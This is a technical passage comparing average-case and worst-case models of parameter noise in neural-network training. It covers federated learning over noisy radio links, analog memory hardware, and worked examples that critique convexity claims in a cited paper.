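# Average-Case and Worst-Case Models of Parameter Noise in Neural-Network Training

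## Parameter noise and how its harm is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Most of them are multipliers, called weights. Training searches for parameter values that make the function fit a set of examples. An ordinary digital computer later runs the network with those values, up to rounding. Some systems don't preserve the values this accurately. A radio link may corrupt parameters on their way from one machine to another, and a memory cell that stores a weight as an electrical quantity stores it only approximately. The network then runs with w + delta, where w is the intended list of parameters and delta is the disturbance, called parameter noise.

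Training can prepare a network for parameter noise in two main ways. One is to treat the noise, delta, as random with a known mean and covariance, and minimise the average loss. The covariance describes how much each component of delta varies and how the components vary together. The other is to allow any delta in a bounded set and minimise the largest loss. Ang, Chen and colleagues call these the expectation-based model and the worst-case model in *Robust Federated Learning With Noisy Communication*.

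### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss L(w) measures how badly a network with parameters w fits the examples. If a network multiplies its input by a single parameter w, and the only example has input 3 and correct output 6, the squared-error loss is (3w − 6)², which is 9 at w = 1 and 0 at w = 2.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. For L(w) = w², it is 2w, so at w = 1 the slope is 2 and decreasing w slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. With a multiplier of 0.1, the first step moves w from 1 to 0.8.

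The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the slopes change. For w² it is the single number 2. For L = w₁² + 10w₂² it has 2 and 20 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a displacement of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.01 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The curvatures 2 and 20 are the eigenvalues of H, and their sum, 22, is its trace. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the curvature determines how much a small disturbance raises the loss.

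A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function, such as w², is also a global minimum. The function (w² − 1)² is non-convex because it has minima at −1 and 1 with a hump of height 1 between them. Networks with more than one layer have non-convex losses like this one, even without noise. For example, if a network's output is w₁w₂x and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0).

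### Noise from a radio link

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that never leave the devices holding them. Wei and Shen (2021), in *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, model this training with noise in both directions. In each round, a server broadcasts the current parameters to a random selection of devices. Each device receives its own corrupted copy, takes several gradient steps from it on its own data, and sends the result back. The server receives each result with further noise, averages the results and begins the next round. Wei and Shen assume only that the noise has zero mean and bounded variance, which may differ between devices and between rounds. Ang and colleagues call the noise in the results the server receives aggregation noise, and the noise in the parameters the devices receive broadcast noise.

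Digital transmission and error correction could remove most of this noise, but they use extra time and bandwidth. Shao, Liew and Gündüz (2021), in *Denoising Noisy Neural Networks*, argue that large networks would need too much of both, and describe an analog alternative in which all devices transmit at once and their signals add up in the air. The server receives the sum of the updates plus one noise vector and divides by the number of devices. With ten devices, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each component shrinks to 0.05 in the average.

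The tolerable noise also depends on whether devices send the whole model or only the change since the last broadcast. Wei and Shen show that, to keep the convergence rate of noiseless training, the signal-to-noise ratio must grow with the square of the round number when devices send whole models, but can stay constant when they send changes. The changes shrink as training settles, so noise at a fixed ratio to them shrinks too.

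Researchers disagree about whether to focus on noise in the upload or the broadcast. Qu, Song and Tsui (2025), in *FedLAM*, begin local training from a noisy received model, but then set broadcast errors aside because a server can transmit at high power. *Rateless Coding for Efficient Model Broadcast in Federated Learning* (2026) instead assumes an error-free upload and a distorted broadcast. Amiri, Gunduz and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence of federated learning over a noisy downlink*, also assume an error-free upload in their convergence analysis. These assumptions depend on the equipment, and each may hold in some systems. The broadcast channel in *Rateless Coding* also switches at random between a good and a bad state, each with its own noise power, so assuming one known variance for such a channel simplifies it.

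### Noise from analog memory

Analog in-memory computing multiplies by weights where they are stored, which saves the energy of moving them to a processor. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes the usual layout, a grid with a memory device at each crossing. Each device has a programmable conductance, which is how easily current passes through it. The inputs are applied as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and by Kirchhoff's law, the currents in a column add up. Each column's total current is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, which is the operation a network layer needs.

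Because weights can be negative but conductances cannot, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, represent each weight as the difference between two conductances. They match the largest weight in a layer to the largest conductance the hardware can reliably program, and scale the rest in proportion. If the largest weight is 0.5 and the largest conductance is 25 units, a weight of 0.2 has a target difference of 10 units. If the pair settles at a difference of 10.5 units, the network runs with a weight of 0.21, and delta for that weight is 0.01. Joshi and colleagues put the error in existing devices at 1 to 10% of the target, which is generally too much for a network that was not trained to tolerate it.

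The size of delta depends on w, an effect that a noise model with one fixed covariance leaves out. One unit of conductance corresponds to a weight change of 0.02 here, but if a single outlying weight raised the layer's maximum to 1, each unit would correspond to 0.04, and the same physical error would disturb every weight in the layer twice as much. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) use this dependence to reduce the error from the devices by rewriting each layer in an equivalent form with lower peaks.

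Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, separate programming error, which stays the same from one use to the next, from read noise and drift (a gradual fall in conductance), which vary with time. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports measurements of stored values 10, 30 and 60 days after programming. Adjusting the read voltage can largely correct the average drift, but a random part that differs from device to device remains. In the expectation-based model, the adjustment removes most of the mean of delta and leaves its spread.

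A single chip has one random draw of programming error, which it keeps until it is reprogrammed. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, conclude that engineers cannot simply copy trained weights from one piece of hardware to another, and that drift may force periodic retraining or recalibration. In a simulation by Karfakis and Gupta, the accuracy of an image classifier, ViT-B/16, fell from 84.5% to 37.4% one day after programming. Some of that loss comes from the coarse converters that turn the analog outputs back into digital numbers, so the drop does not measure weight noise alone.

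### Other kinds of noise

In machine learning, "noise" refers to several things, and results about one kind may not hold for another. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by when they enter a training step. Noise on the inputs and target outputs enters first. Noise on the weights and activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) enters while the network computes its output, and gradient noise enters after the loss is computed.

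In the one-parameter network, let w = 2, with input 3 and correct output 6. Adding 0.5 to the input changes the output to 2 × 3.5 = 7, an error of 1. Adding 0.5 to the parameter changes the output to 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, an error of 1.5. Adding 0.5 to the label leaves the output at 6 but changes the target to 6.5. The output error is the noise multiplied by the weight in the first case and by the input in the second.

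*The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) works out how noise in the inputs, weights and outputs changes the training objective. Input noise favours networks whose output changes smoothly with the input, and weight noise favours smoothness with respect to the weights. Weak output noise only adds a constant to the objective. In An's simulations, input noise improved performance on unseen examples in both a regression and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only in classification. This evidence is limited, but it is enough to show that input noise and weight noise are not interchangeable.

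Label noise usually means that an example has the wrong class label, which is a cruder error than a shift of 0.5. It is a defect in the data, and Ferianc and colleagues distinguish it from noise that a designer adds on purpose.

Parameter noise closely resembles gradient noise. Ordinary training estimates the gradient at the current parameters from a small random batch of examples, which makes the estimate inexact. Parameter noise introduces error by shifting the point at which the gradient is computed. For L(w) = w² at w = 1, a disturbance of 0.5 yields the gradient at 1.5, which is 3 instead of 2. The error of 1 equals the Hessian times the disturbance, 2 × 0.5, and a single step is not enough to tell which kind of noise caused it. In federated learning the two are even harder to distinguish, because noise on a transmitted change enters the average just as gradient noise would and then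 stays in the global model. Wei and Shen use this similarity in their analysis, which tolerates communication noise as long as it does not dominate the noise from random batches.

Not all noise in analog hardware is parameter noise. In *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024) add noise after the activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. They argue that the circuits for these functions are more complex than passive connections and more likely to introduce noise.

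### Noise during training and noise in use

Shao and colleagues divide noisy networks into two classes. In the first, noise enters only after training, as when an engineer writes trained weights into analog memory. In the second, noise is present during training, but the finished network runs without it.

A standard remedy for the first class is to add artificial noise during training so that the network learns weights that tolerate it. Joshi and colleagues add random noise to the weights while the network computes its output, but not when they compute the gradient or update the weights. This is possible because the training computer holds the exact weights throughout. With a noisy radio link, nobody can leave the noise out. Shao and colleagues state that the remedy does not work for the second class, where the difficulty is reaching good parameters at all.

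If the finished network runs without noise, its quality depends on L(w) at the parameters where training stopped, regardless of the noise during training. If it runs with noise, its quality depends on L(w + delta). Both cases can occur in federated learning. A server that keeps the final average runs it without noise, but a device that uses the last broadcast runs a corrupted copy.

### Nominal, expected and worst-case loss

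Three losses describe how well a network with parameters w performs. The nominal loss, L(w), is the loss with no disturbance to the parameters. The expected loss is the average of L(w + delta) over the probability distribution of the disturbance delta. The worst-case loss is the largest value of L(w + delta) for any delta in the uncertainty set, which is the set of disturbances the designer chooses to allow.

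Take L(w) = w² at w = 1, and let delta be +0.5 or −0.5 at even odds. The nominal loss is 1. The disturbed parameter is 1.5 or 0.5, with losses of 2.25 and 0.25, so the expected loss is their average, 1.25. The worst-case loss is 2.25. The same calculation at two neighbouring points shows that the gaps behave differently:

| w | Nominal loss | Expected loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
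| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.25 |

The expected loss, w² + 0.25, exceeds the nominal loss by the same amount at every w. The worst-case loss, (|w| + 0.5)², exceeds the nominal loss by more as |w| grows, because the most harmful disturbance always points uphill and the slope is steeper farther from zero.

Probabilities affect only the expected loss. Suppose that delta is zero 98% of the time, +0.5 1% of the time, and −0.5 1% of the time. At w = 1, the expected loss drops to 1.005, while the worst-case loss remains 2.25. The worst-case loss also stays the same if delta can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, because a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends.

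On a non-convex function, noise can lower the expected loss below the nominal loss. For example, (w² − 1)² has a local maximum at w = 0, where the nominal loss is 1, and a disturbance of 0.5 in either direction lowers the loss to 0.5625. The worst-case loss cannot be lower than the nominal loss if the uncertainty set includes delta = 0.

Nobody can list the disturbances in this way for a real network, so experimenters estimate the average by sampling. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, for example, uses 500 simulated draws of the random drift. Sampling is less useful for the worst case, because the largest loss among 500 draws from the uncertainty set is only a lower bound on the largest loss in the set. With thousands or millions of parameters, random draws will almost never come near the most harmful direction.

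## Two descriptions of the noise: known moments or a bounded set

Computing an expected or worst-case loss requires a description of the noise. Ang and colleagues describe it in two ways for the same federated system, in which the noise delta for device j is the sum of the aggregation noise and that device's broadcast noise.

### The definitions

In the expectation-based model, the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The noise therefore has the same variance in every parameter and is uncorrelated between parameters. This variance is σ² for the aggregation noise and σⱼ² for the broadcast noise at device j.

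Ang and colleagues then minimise the average squared loss rather than the usual average loss. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so their objective also penalises a loss that varies from draw to draw. Suppose two equally likely disturbances give network A losses of 1 and 1, and network B losses of 0 and 1.8. B has the lower average loss (0.9 against 1), but A has the lower average squared loss (1 against 1.62).

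In the worst-case model, delta can be any vector whose squared Euclidean norm is at most a given limit. For the broadcast noise this limit is σⱼ², so the uncertainty set is a ball of radius σⱼ around zero. Training minimises the largest loss over this ball. Squaring the loss would make no difference here, because the disturbance that maximises a non-negative loss also maximises its square.

The 2019 preprint labels both definitions "Worst-Case Robust Model", an error that Ang and colleagues correct in the accepted manuscript. Both versions call σⱼ² the radius of the ball, although it limits the squared length of the noise vector. In the average-case model, σⱼ² is instead the variance of each component. In a network with 10,000 parameters, a variance of 1 per component gives an average squared length of 10,000, while setting σⱼ² to 1 in the worst-case model limits the squared length to 1.

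The two models require different knowledge. According to *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015), stochastic optimisation needs a known or estimated probability distribution, while robust optimisation needs a set that the user specifies. Repeated measurements give estimates of the error's mean and covariance but not a firm upper limit, so in practice the user often chooses a limit by judging what is probable. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) describes the set as containing the scenarios that are likely enough to consider.

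### Origins in optimisation and antenna design

Both models predate their use on neural networks. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) traces stochastic optimisation at least as far back as George Dantzig's original paper, and credits Soyster with an early set-based model in which every uncertain coefficient may deviate at once. Robust optimisation grew quickly after work by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and by El Ghaoui and colleagues in the late 1990s, when faster computers and new algorithms for convex problems made it practical.

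Ang and colleagues took their definitions from radio engineering. A transmitter with several antennas can direct its signal by adjusting the strength and timing of each antenna's output, a technique called beamforming. To do so it needs an estimate of the channel, the numbers that describe how each antenna's signal reaches the receiver. In *Robust adaptive beamforming using worst-case performance optimization* (2003), Vorobyov, Gershman and Luo start from the observation that even slightly wrong information about the incoming signal can badly degrade an adaptive antenna array. Ang and colleagues cite that paper, and an earlier one of their own on analog computation over radio links, for both definitions. *Over-the-Air Computation for 6G* (2022), a survey of the technique in which transmitted signals add up in the air, uses the same two names, "expectation-based" and "worst-case".

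*Robust Beamforming for Wireless Information and Power Transmission* (Xiang and Tao, 2012) gives an exact formula for the worst error in one setting. A transmitter sends energy to a receiver and knows the channel between them only up to an error of length ε. The received energy is the square of an inner product between the channel and the antenna settings. The most harmful error points against the beam and reduces that inner product by ε√P, where P is the transmit power. If the estimated channel has length 2, P is 10 and the beam points straight at the receiver, the energy without error is 10 × 2² = 40. With ε = 0.1, it can fall to 10 × 1.9² = 36.1.

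If the error is instead random, with zero mean, a root-mean-square length of 0.1 and equal variance across four antennas, the average energy rises very slightly, to 40.025. Changes in the inner product cancel on average, but squaring leaves a small positive remainder. A designer who looked only at the average would see no reason to protect against this error.

The definitions of these models carry over to networks unchanged, but the exact formula for the worst error does not. In beamforming, the error is in the channel and the designer chooses the antenna settings, so the error enters through a simple inner product. In a network, the error is in the parameters that training chooses, and it passes through every later layer.

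### Chance, rounding and adversaries

The physical source of the noise sometimes determines which model to use. Thermal noise in a radio receiver is random, and engineers can measure its power. A Gaussian model puts no bound on the size of this noise, so no finite ball contains every draw.

Rounding error, by contrast, has a hard limit. If a device rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 0.01, no error exceeds 0.005. *Interference Exploitation for Radar and Cellular Coexistence* (2017) uses this limit to justify a bounded model for channel estimates that a receiver rounds before sending them back. When the rounding steps are uniform, spheres of known size cover the possible errors.

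An adversary who can see w and alter it will choose the most harmful change available. We can learn almost nothing about that choice from an average over random draws, so the worst-case model is the natural one, provided that something actually limits the size of the change. Ang and colleagues instead apply their worst-case model to communication noise. They mention malicious updates as a problem that other researchers address by detecting and discarding them.

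Designers may also use a bounded set to describe random noise. *Computationally Efficient Robust Beamforming for SINR Balancing in Multicell Downlink* (2013) gives two reasons. The statistics of channel errors are mostly unavailable because many effects contribute to the errors, and even with good statistics, exact limits on the probability of failure are usually too hard to compute. Designers who know the mean and covariance can instead work with average powers, as *A Theoretical Performance Bound for Joint Beamformer Design of Wireless Fronthaul* (2021) does.

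In an experiment by Bertsimas and colleagues, a small error in the assumed distribution was enough for a robust method to beat a stochastic one. They divided an investment among ten assets, using 300 past monthly returns. The stochastic method treated those returns as the exact distribution and minimised the probability of losing money for a given expected return. Three robust methods instead required the investment not to lose money for any return in a set. On the original data, the stochastic method did best, but its probability of loss was at most about 2 to 3% lower than that of the better robust methods. After the researchers changed every return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the stochastic method in every comparison.

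This was a single random trial, although Bertsimas and colleagues call the result typical. An investment's return is also linear in the asset returns, which makes it much simpler than a network's loss. The set that withstood the changes best had looked too cautious on the original data.

### What the mean and covariance leave open

The expectation-based model is often described as needing only the mean and covariance of the noise. That is true for a quadratic loss, but other losses depend on more. Take the loss w⁴ at w = 0, so that the disturbed loss is delta⁴, and compare three kinds of noise with mean zero and variance σ²:

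| Noise | Average of w² at w = 0 | Average of w⁴ at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| +σ or −σ at even odds | σ² | σ⁴ |
| Gaussian | σ² | 3σ⁴ |
| 0 in 99% of draws, +10σ in 0.5%, −10σ in 0.5% | σ² | 100σ⁴ |

With σ = 0.5, the averages of w⁴ are 0.0625, 0.1875 and 6.25. The average can't fall below σ⁴, because the average of delta⁴ is at least the square of the average of delta². The average has no upper limit, since large disturbances can become rarer and larger while the variance stays the same.

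Ang and colleagues close this gap by assuming Gaussian noise, although their stated training problem includes only the mean and covariance as conditions. Wei and Shen's weaker assumption of zero mean and bounded variance leaves it open. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) places methods that work with imperfectly known distributions between stochastic and robust optimisation. For w⁴, even such a method needs more than the mean and covariance, because these allow the average of w⁴ to be arbitrarily large.

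### Adding noise from several sources

Ang and colleagues add the variances of the aggregation noise and the broadcast noise, giving a total of σ² + σⱼ² in each component. This sum requires the two noises to be uncorrelated. Their accepted manuscript states that the broadcast noises at different devices are uncorrelated, but it does not state this for aggregation and broadcast noise. The assumption is reasonable for separate transmissions. If both variances are 1, the total is 2 without correlation but could be anywhere from 0 to 4 with it.

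If two disturbances are bounded by radii r₁ and r₂, their sum can have length up to r₁ + r₂, which it reaches when they point the same way. Ang and colleagues instead add the squared radii, giving the combined region a size of σ² + σⱼ². With two radii of 1, their formula allows a squared length of 2, but the squared length can reach 4. For L(w) = w² at w = 1, the worst-case loss is (1 + 2)² = 9. A ball with squared radius 2 gives only (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83, so a designer relying on it would underestimate the worst loss by more than a third.

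The correct limit on the squared length is (σ + σⱼ)². Ang and colleagues write their training problem with a general limit on the total noise, so anyone can insert this value without changing the method.

Adding squared lengths describes typical random disturbances in a large network. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the sum of two random vectors of length 1 usually has a squared length between 1.96 and 2.04, close to the value of 2 for exactly perpendicular vectors. The worst-case model, however, has to cover every pair of vectors in the two balls, including pairs that point in the same direction.

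Averaging over more devices reduces the noise under the expectation-based model but does not change the worst-case limit. Suppose ten devices each upload parameters with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the server averages them with equal weight. The noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√10, or about 0.32σ. If each upload instead has an error of length at most r, the average can still have an error of length r, because all ten errors may be the same vector of length r.

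### Matching a ball to Gaussian noise

To compare the two models on the same noise, a designer has to convert a variance into a radius. If each of the d parameters receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ², the squared length of the noise vector has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d). The standard deviation grows more slowly with d than the mean does, so for large d the length concentrates near σ√d. For d = 10,000, the squared length is 10,000σ² give or take about 141σ², and nearly every draw has a length close to 100σ.

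A ball of radius σ therefore captures very different shares of the noise at different sizes of network:

| Parameters d | Typical length σ√d | Share of draws within radius σ | Radius holding 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 68% | 1.96σ |
| 2 | 1.41σ | 39% | 2.45σ |
| 10 | 3.16σ | 0.017% | 4.28σ |
| 100 | 10σ | practically 0 | 11.15σ |
| 10,000 | 100σ | practically 0 | 101.16σ |

Ang and colleagues set both the variance and the squared radius to 1 in their simulations, so for any network of realistic size the Gaussian noise was far larger than any noise vector in the ball.

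In *Outage Constrained Robust Transmit Optimization for Multiuser MISO Downlinks*, Wang, So and colleagues (2011) use the last column's calculation to turn a probability requirement into a worst-case problem. They choose a ball that contains, say, 95% of the draws and require the design to work for every disturbance in it, which ensures that it works at least 95% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the function, so it also applies to a network's loss. For a network with real-valued parameters, the ball's radius is σ times the square root of the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussian variables. Channels have complex values, so Wang and colleagues double the degrees of freedom and halve the 95% point before taking the root.

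This method can be much too cautious, because a draw outside the ball need not be harmful. Suppose the loss changes linearly with the disturbance, which is approximately true when the disturbance is small and the gradient g is not zero. The largest increase over a ball of radius r is then r times the length of g. Under Gaussian noise, the increase is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ times the length of g, regardless of the number of parameters, and it stays below 1.64 standard deviations in 95% of draws. A ball of radius 1.64σ therefore gives a limit that holds 95% of the time, even with d = 100, when the ball contains almost none of the draws. The radius of 11.15σ is almost seven times as large as necessary for this loss.

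If the designer knows only the mean and covariance of the noise, and not the shape of its distribution, the radius must be larger. Bertsimas and colleagues report that, for a linear requirement, a radius of k standard deviations limits the probability of failure to 1/(1 + k²). Limiting it to 5% requires k = 4.36, compared with 1.64 for Gaussian noise.

For a curved loss, a designer can't generally use either of these smaller radii. Wang and colleagues handled quadratic functions by bounding the probability of failure directly. They found that one such bound gave better designs than the ball, though it generally took more computation.

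### Balls, boxes and scaled sets

The bounded set can be a ball, which limits the total length of the disturbance, or a box, which limits each component separately and so suits rounding. If there are 10,000 weights and each has a rounding error of at most 0.005, the smallest ball that contains the whole box has radius 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5. That ball also contains a disturbance that changes a single weight by 0.5, which is 100 times the largest rounding error.

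An ellipsoid is a stretched ball that allows larger errors in some directions than in others. Bertsimas and colleagues describe ellipsoids whose shape comes from the covariance, so the set extends farthest in the directions where the noise varies most. If the covariance is σ²I, the ellipsoid is a ball. *Distributed Robust Multi-Cell Coordinated Beamforming with Imperfect CSI* (2011) uses the same construction for channel errors, with the ball as a special case.

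For analog memory, where the error depends on the stored value, a designer might scale the set to each weight. Take two weights, 10 and 1, and a loss with slopes of 3 and 4 that is linear over the range of the noise. A ball of radius 1, a box with sides from −1 to 1, and an ellipsoid that allows each weight an error of up to 10% of its value give different worst disturbances:

| Uncertainty set | Worst disturbance | Increase in loss |
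|---|---|---|
| Ball | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Box | (1, 1) | 7 |
| Scaled ellipsoid | (0.99, 0.01) | 3.03 |

The worst disturbance in the ball moves the second weight more, because the loss is steeper there. In the scaled ellipsoid, the worst disturbance moves almost only the first, because a weight of 10 may move ten times as far as a weight of 1. In the box, both weights may move by their full amount at once. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a compromise, due to Bertsimas and Sim, in which only a chosen number of components may deviate. If only one weight may move, by up to 1, the largest increase in the loss here is 4. Such a set might suit a chip on which a few memory cells fail badly and the rest work well.

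Scaling also matters because different parameters can produce the same network. The network with output w₁w₂x from the earlier example computes the same function at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output for x = 1 from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second, so a ball of fixed radius allows a much larger output change at (10, 0.1). Raising the second weight by 10% instead gives 1.1 in both cases.

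The right description depends on the hardware. A fixed error in every weight would harm the network at (10, 0.1) more, and a designer who used a scaled set would miss that harm. In the analog chips that Joshi and colleagues describe, the largest weight in a layer determines how a conductance error translates into a weight error. A set for such a chip might therefore need one scale per layer as well as a part that grows with the size of each weight, and both would change as training changes w.

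## Whether the expectation makes training non-convex

Ang and colleagues write of their training problem, "Due to the expectation calculation, the objective function is non-convex." They therefore replace the expectation with a regulariser, a term added to the ordinary loss, and call the new problem "deterministic and convex". Neither claim holds in general, because averaging never makes a convex loss non-convex, and adding their regulariser can make one non-convex.

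### Averages, maxima and squares of convex losses

Suppose L is convex. Then for any parameters a and b, and any t between 0 and 1, L(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ tL(a) + (1 − t)L(b). A fixed disturbance delta only slides the graph of L sideways, so for every delta

L(ta + (1 − t)b + delta) ≤ tL(a + delta) + (1 − t)L(b + delta).

Averaging both sides over delta preserves the inequality, so the expected loss is convex. This holds for any noise distribution, as long as it is the same at every w and the average is finite.

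The worst-case loss is convex too. Let M(w) be the largest value of L(w + delta) over the uncertainty set. For every delta in the set, the right-hand side above is at most tM(a) + (1 − t)M(b), so the left-hand side is too. The largest value of the left-hand side over the set is M(ta + (1 − t)b), so M(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ tM(a) + (1 − t)M(b).

Ang and colleagues average the squared loss. If L is never negative, squaring both sides of the first inequality preserves it, and the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. So L² is convex, and so is its average. This can fail if L is sometimes negative. For example, w² − 1 is convex, but its square is the earlier non-convex function with two minima. Squared error and the other usual training losses are never negative.

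Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, state the result for averages as an "obvious consequence" of taking an expectation. Dropout sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training and scales up the rest. A linear classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, so zeroing an input has the same effect as zeroing its weight, which makes dropout a kind of parameter noise in this setting.

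The size of dropout noise depends on the weights, but the proof still works because w + delta is a linear function of w in every draw. Other kinds of dependence can make the proof fail. If L(w) = w² and the noise has mean zero and variance 4/(1 + w²), the expected loss is w² + 4/(1 + w²), which is 4 at w = 0 and 3 at w = ±1, so it is not convex. Engineers working with analog memory, where the error varies with the stored weight, would have to check for this. Ang and colleagues use a fixed covariance, so this exception does not support their claim.

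### Where the non-convexity comes from

To prove that training converges, Ang and colleagues assume that the loss on every device is convex. If each loss is also non-negative, their expected squared loss must be convex, which contradicts their reason for replacing it. In the accepted manuscript, they add that the convergence rate is hard to prove for a non-convex loss.

The examples of typical losses include both convex and non-convex ones. Linear regression has a convex loss, as does the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of a boundary or too close to it. K-means, which sorts data points around movable centres, is non-convex even without noise. With one data point at 0 and two centres w₁ and w₂, its loss is half the smaller of w₁² and w₂². It is 0 at (0, 2) and (2, 0), but 0.5 at their midpoint, (1, 1). Cross-entropy, a standard loss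 for classification, is convex for a linear classifier but generally not for a network with several layers.

Ang and colleagues train an SVM to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Because the model is an SVM, the expected loss they avoided minimising was convex in these experiments.

Research on dropout also points to the network as the source of non-convexity. By Jensen's inequality, noise with mean zero cannot lower the average of a convex loss. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, use this to show that such noise on the inputs never lowers the average loss of a generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), noise can lower the average loss of a deep network. The averaging is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the network.

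The most charitable reading is that Ang and colleagues treated two separate difficulties as one. Their worst-case method adapts an algorithm from *A Parallel Stochastic Approximation Method for Nonconvex Multi-Agent Optimization Problems* (Yang, Scutari and colleagues, 2014), which lists the difficulties separately: the objective functions are non-convex, and the expected value cannot be computed accurately. *Parallel Stochastic Optimization Framework for Large-Scale Non-Convex Stochastic Problems* (2019) has a similar phrase, "due to the expectation involved", but concludes only that the objective has no closed form, meaning no explicit formula. If Ang and colleagues meant that a network's loss is non-convex and that its expectation is hard to calculate, they were right.

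This reading is hard to reconcile with a later passage, where they say that the random noise itself causes the non-convexity. One of Yang and colleagues' examples also contradicts that claim. It maximises the average data rate of several transmitters that share a receiver, and the rate is concave (the equivalent of convexity for a maximisation problem) both before and after averaging. A more recent paper on the same kind of federated system, *Robust Federated Learning against Model Perturbation in Edge Networks* (2025), attributes the non-convexity to the loss function.

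### Noise can smooth a non-convex loss

Averaging can even make a non-convex loss convex. Take L(w) = w² + cos(3w), a bowl with ripples, and add Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The average of (w + delta)² is w² + σ². For the ripples,

cos(3w + 3delta) = cos(3w)cos(3delta) − sin(3w)sin(3delta).

The average of sin(3delta) is zero because positive and negative disturbances cancel, and the average of cos(3delta) is exp(−9σ²/2). The expected loss is therefore w² + σ² + exp(−9σ²/2)cos(3w). Its second derivative, 2 − 9exp(−9σ²/2)cos(3w), is smallest where the cosine is 1:

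| σ | Factor multiplying the ripples | Smallest second derivative | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −7 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | −0.92 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.198 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.011 | 1.90 | Yes |

The change happens at about σ = 0.58. Below that the noise shrinks the ripples but does not remove all the non-convexity.

Smoothing also moves the minimum. Without noise, this loss has two minima near w = ±0.85, where it is about −0.11. At σ = 1, the only minimum of the expected loss is w = 0, where the nominal loss is 1. This is the right choice if the finished network runs with this noise, but a poor one if it runs without noise, because w = 0 is a local maximum of the nominal loss.

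Optimisation researchers add noise on purpose to get this effect. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) describes the classical method, which averages a difficult function over Gaussian noise, then gradually reduces σ and tracks the minimum as the smoothed function approaches the original. The smoothed function has the same formula as the expected loss in the expectation-based model. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) traces the idea to 1987 work by Blake and Zisserman, which led to many years of research in computer vision.

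*Anisotropic Gaussian Smoothing for Gradient-based Optimization* (2024) allows the amount of noise to differ between directions. One of its examples is the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local minima. Smoothing the two-dimensional version in both directions makes it fully convex. If a function's slope is bounded but jumps from one value to another, Gaussian smoothing also makes the slope change gradually, which suits gradient descent.

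### Why smoothing does not make deep networks convex

The earlier network with output w₁w₂x and loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is enough to show the problem. Independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² on each weight gives the expected loss

(w₁² + σ²)(w₂² + σ²) − 2w₁w₂ + 1.

With σ = 1, the expected loss is 15 at (3, 1) and (1, 3) but 18 at their midpoint, (2, 2), so it is not convex. For any σ, it curves downwards at (w, w) in the direction (1, −1) when w² exceeds 1 + σ². So no fixed amount of noise makes the expected loss convex everywhere, even for this two-weight network.

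Noise does simplify the function in another way. For σ below 1, the expected loss has two minima, with both weights equal to √(1 − σ²) or both equal to −√(1 − σ²). At σ = 1 the two minima merge at (0, 0), where the network's output does not depend on its input. Training would then be easier, but the resulting network would be useless once the noise was removed.

Existing guarantees for smoothing are also limited. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) proves convergence to a global minimum for one family of non-convex functions, and reports that gradual smoothing sped up the training of a neural network. The proof applies to a network only if its loss belongs to that family, which faster training does not establish. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization* (2023) mentions an earlier bound on the quality of the final solution under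 Gaussian smoothing, but notes that it came without a practical algorithm.

These methods can start with heavy noise and reduce it because the noise is artificial. Training does not control the noise level of a radio link or memory chip, which may be too low to smooth the loss or too high for a good network to keep working. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* treats the errors from small random batches as noise that smooths the loss, so ordinary training may produce part of the effect even on an error-free digital computer.

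### The regularised problem can be non-convex

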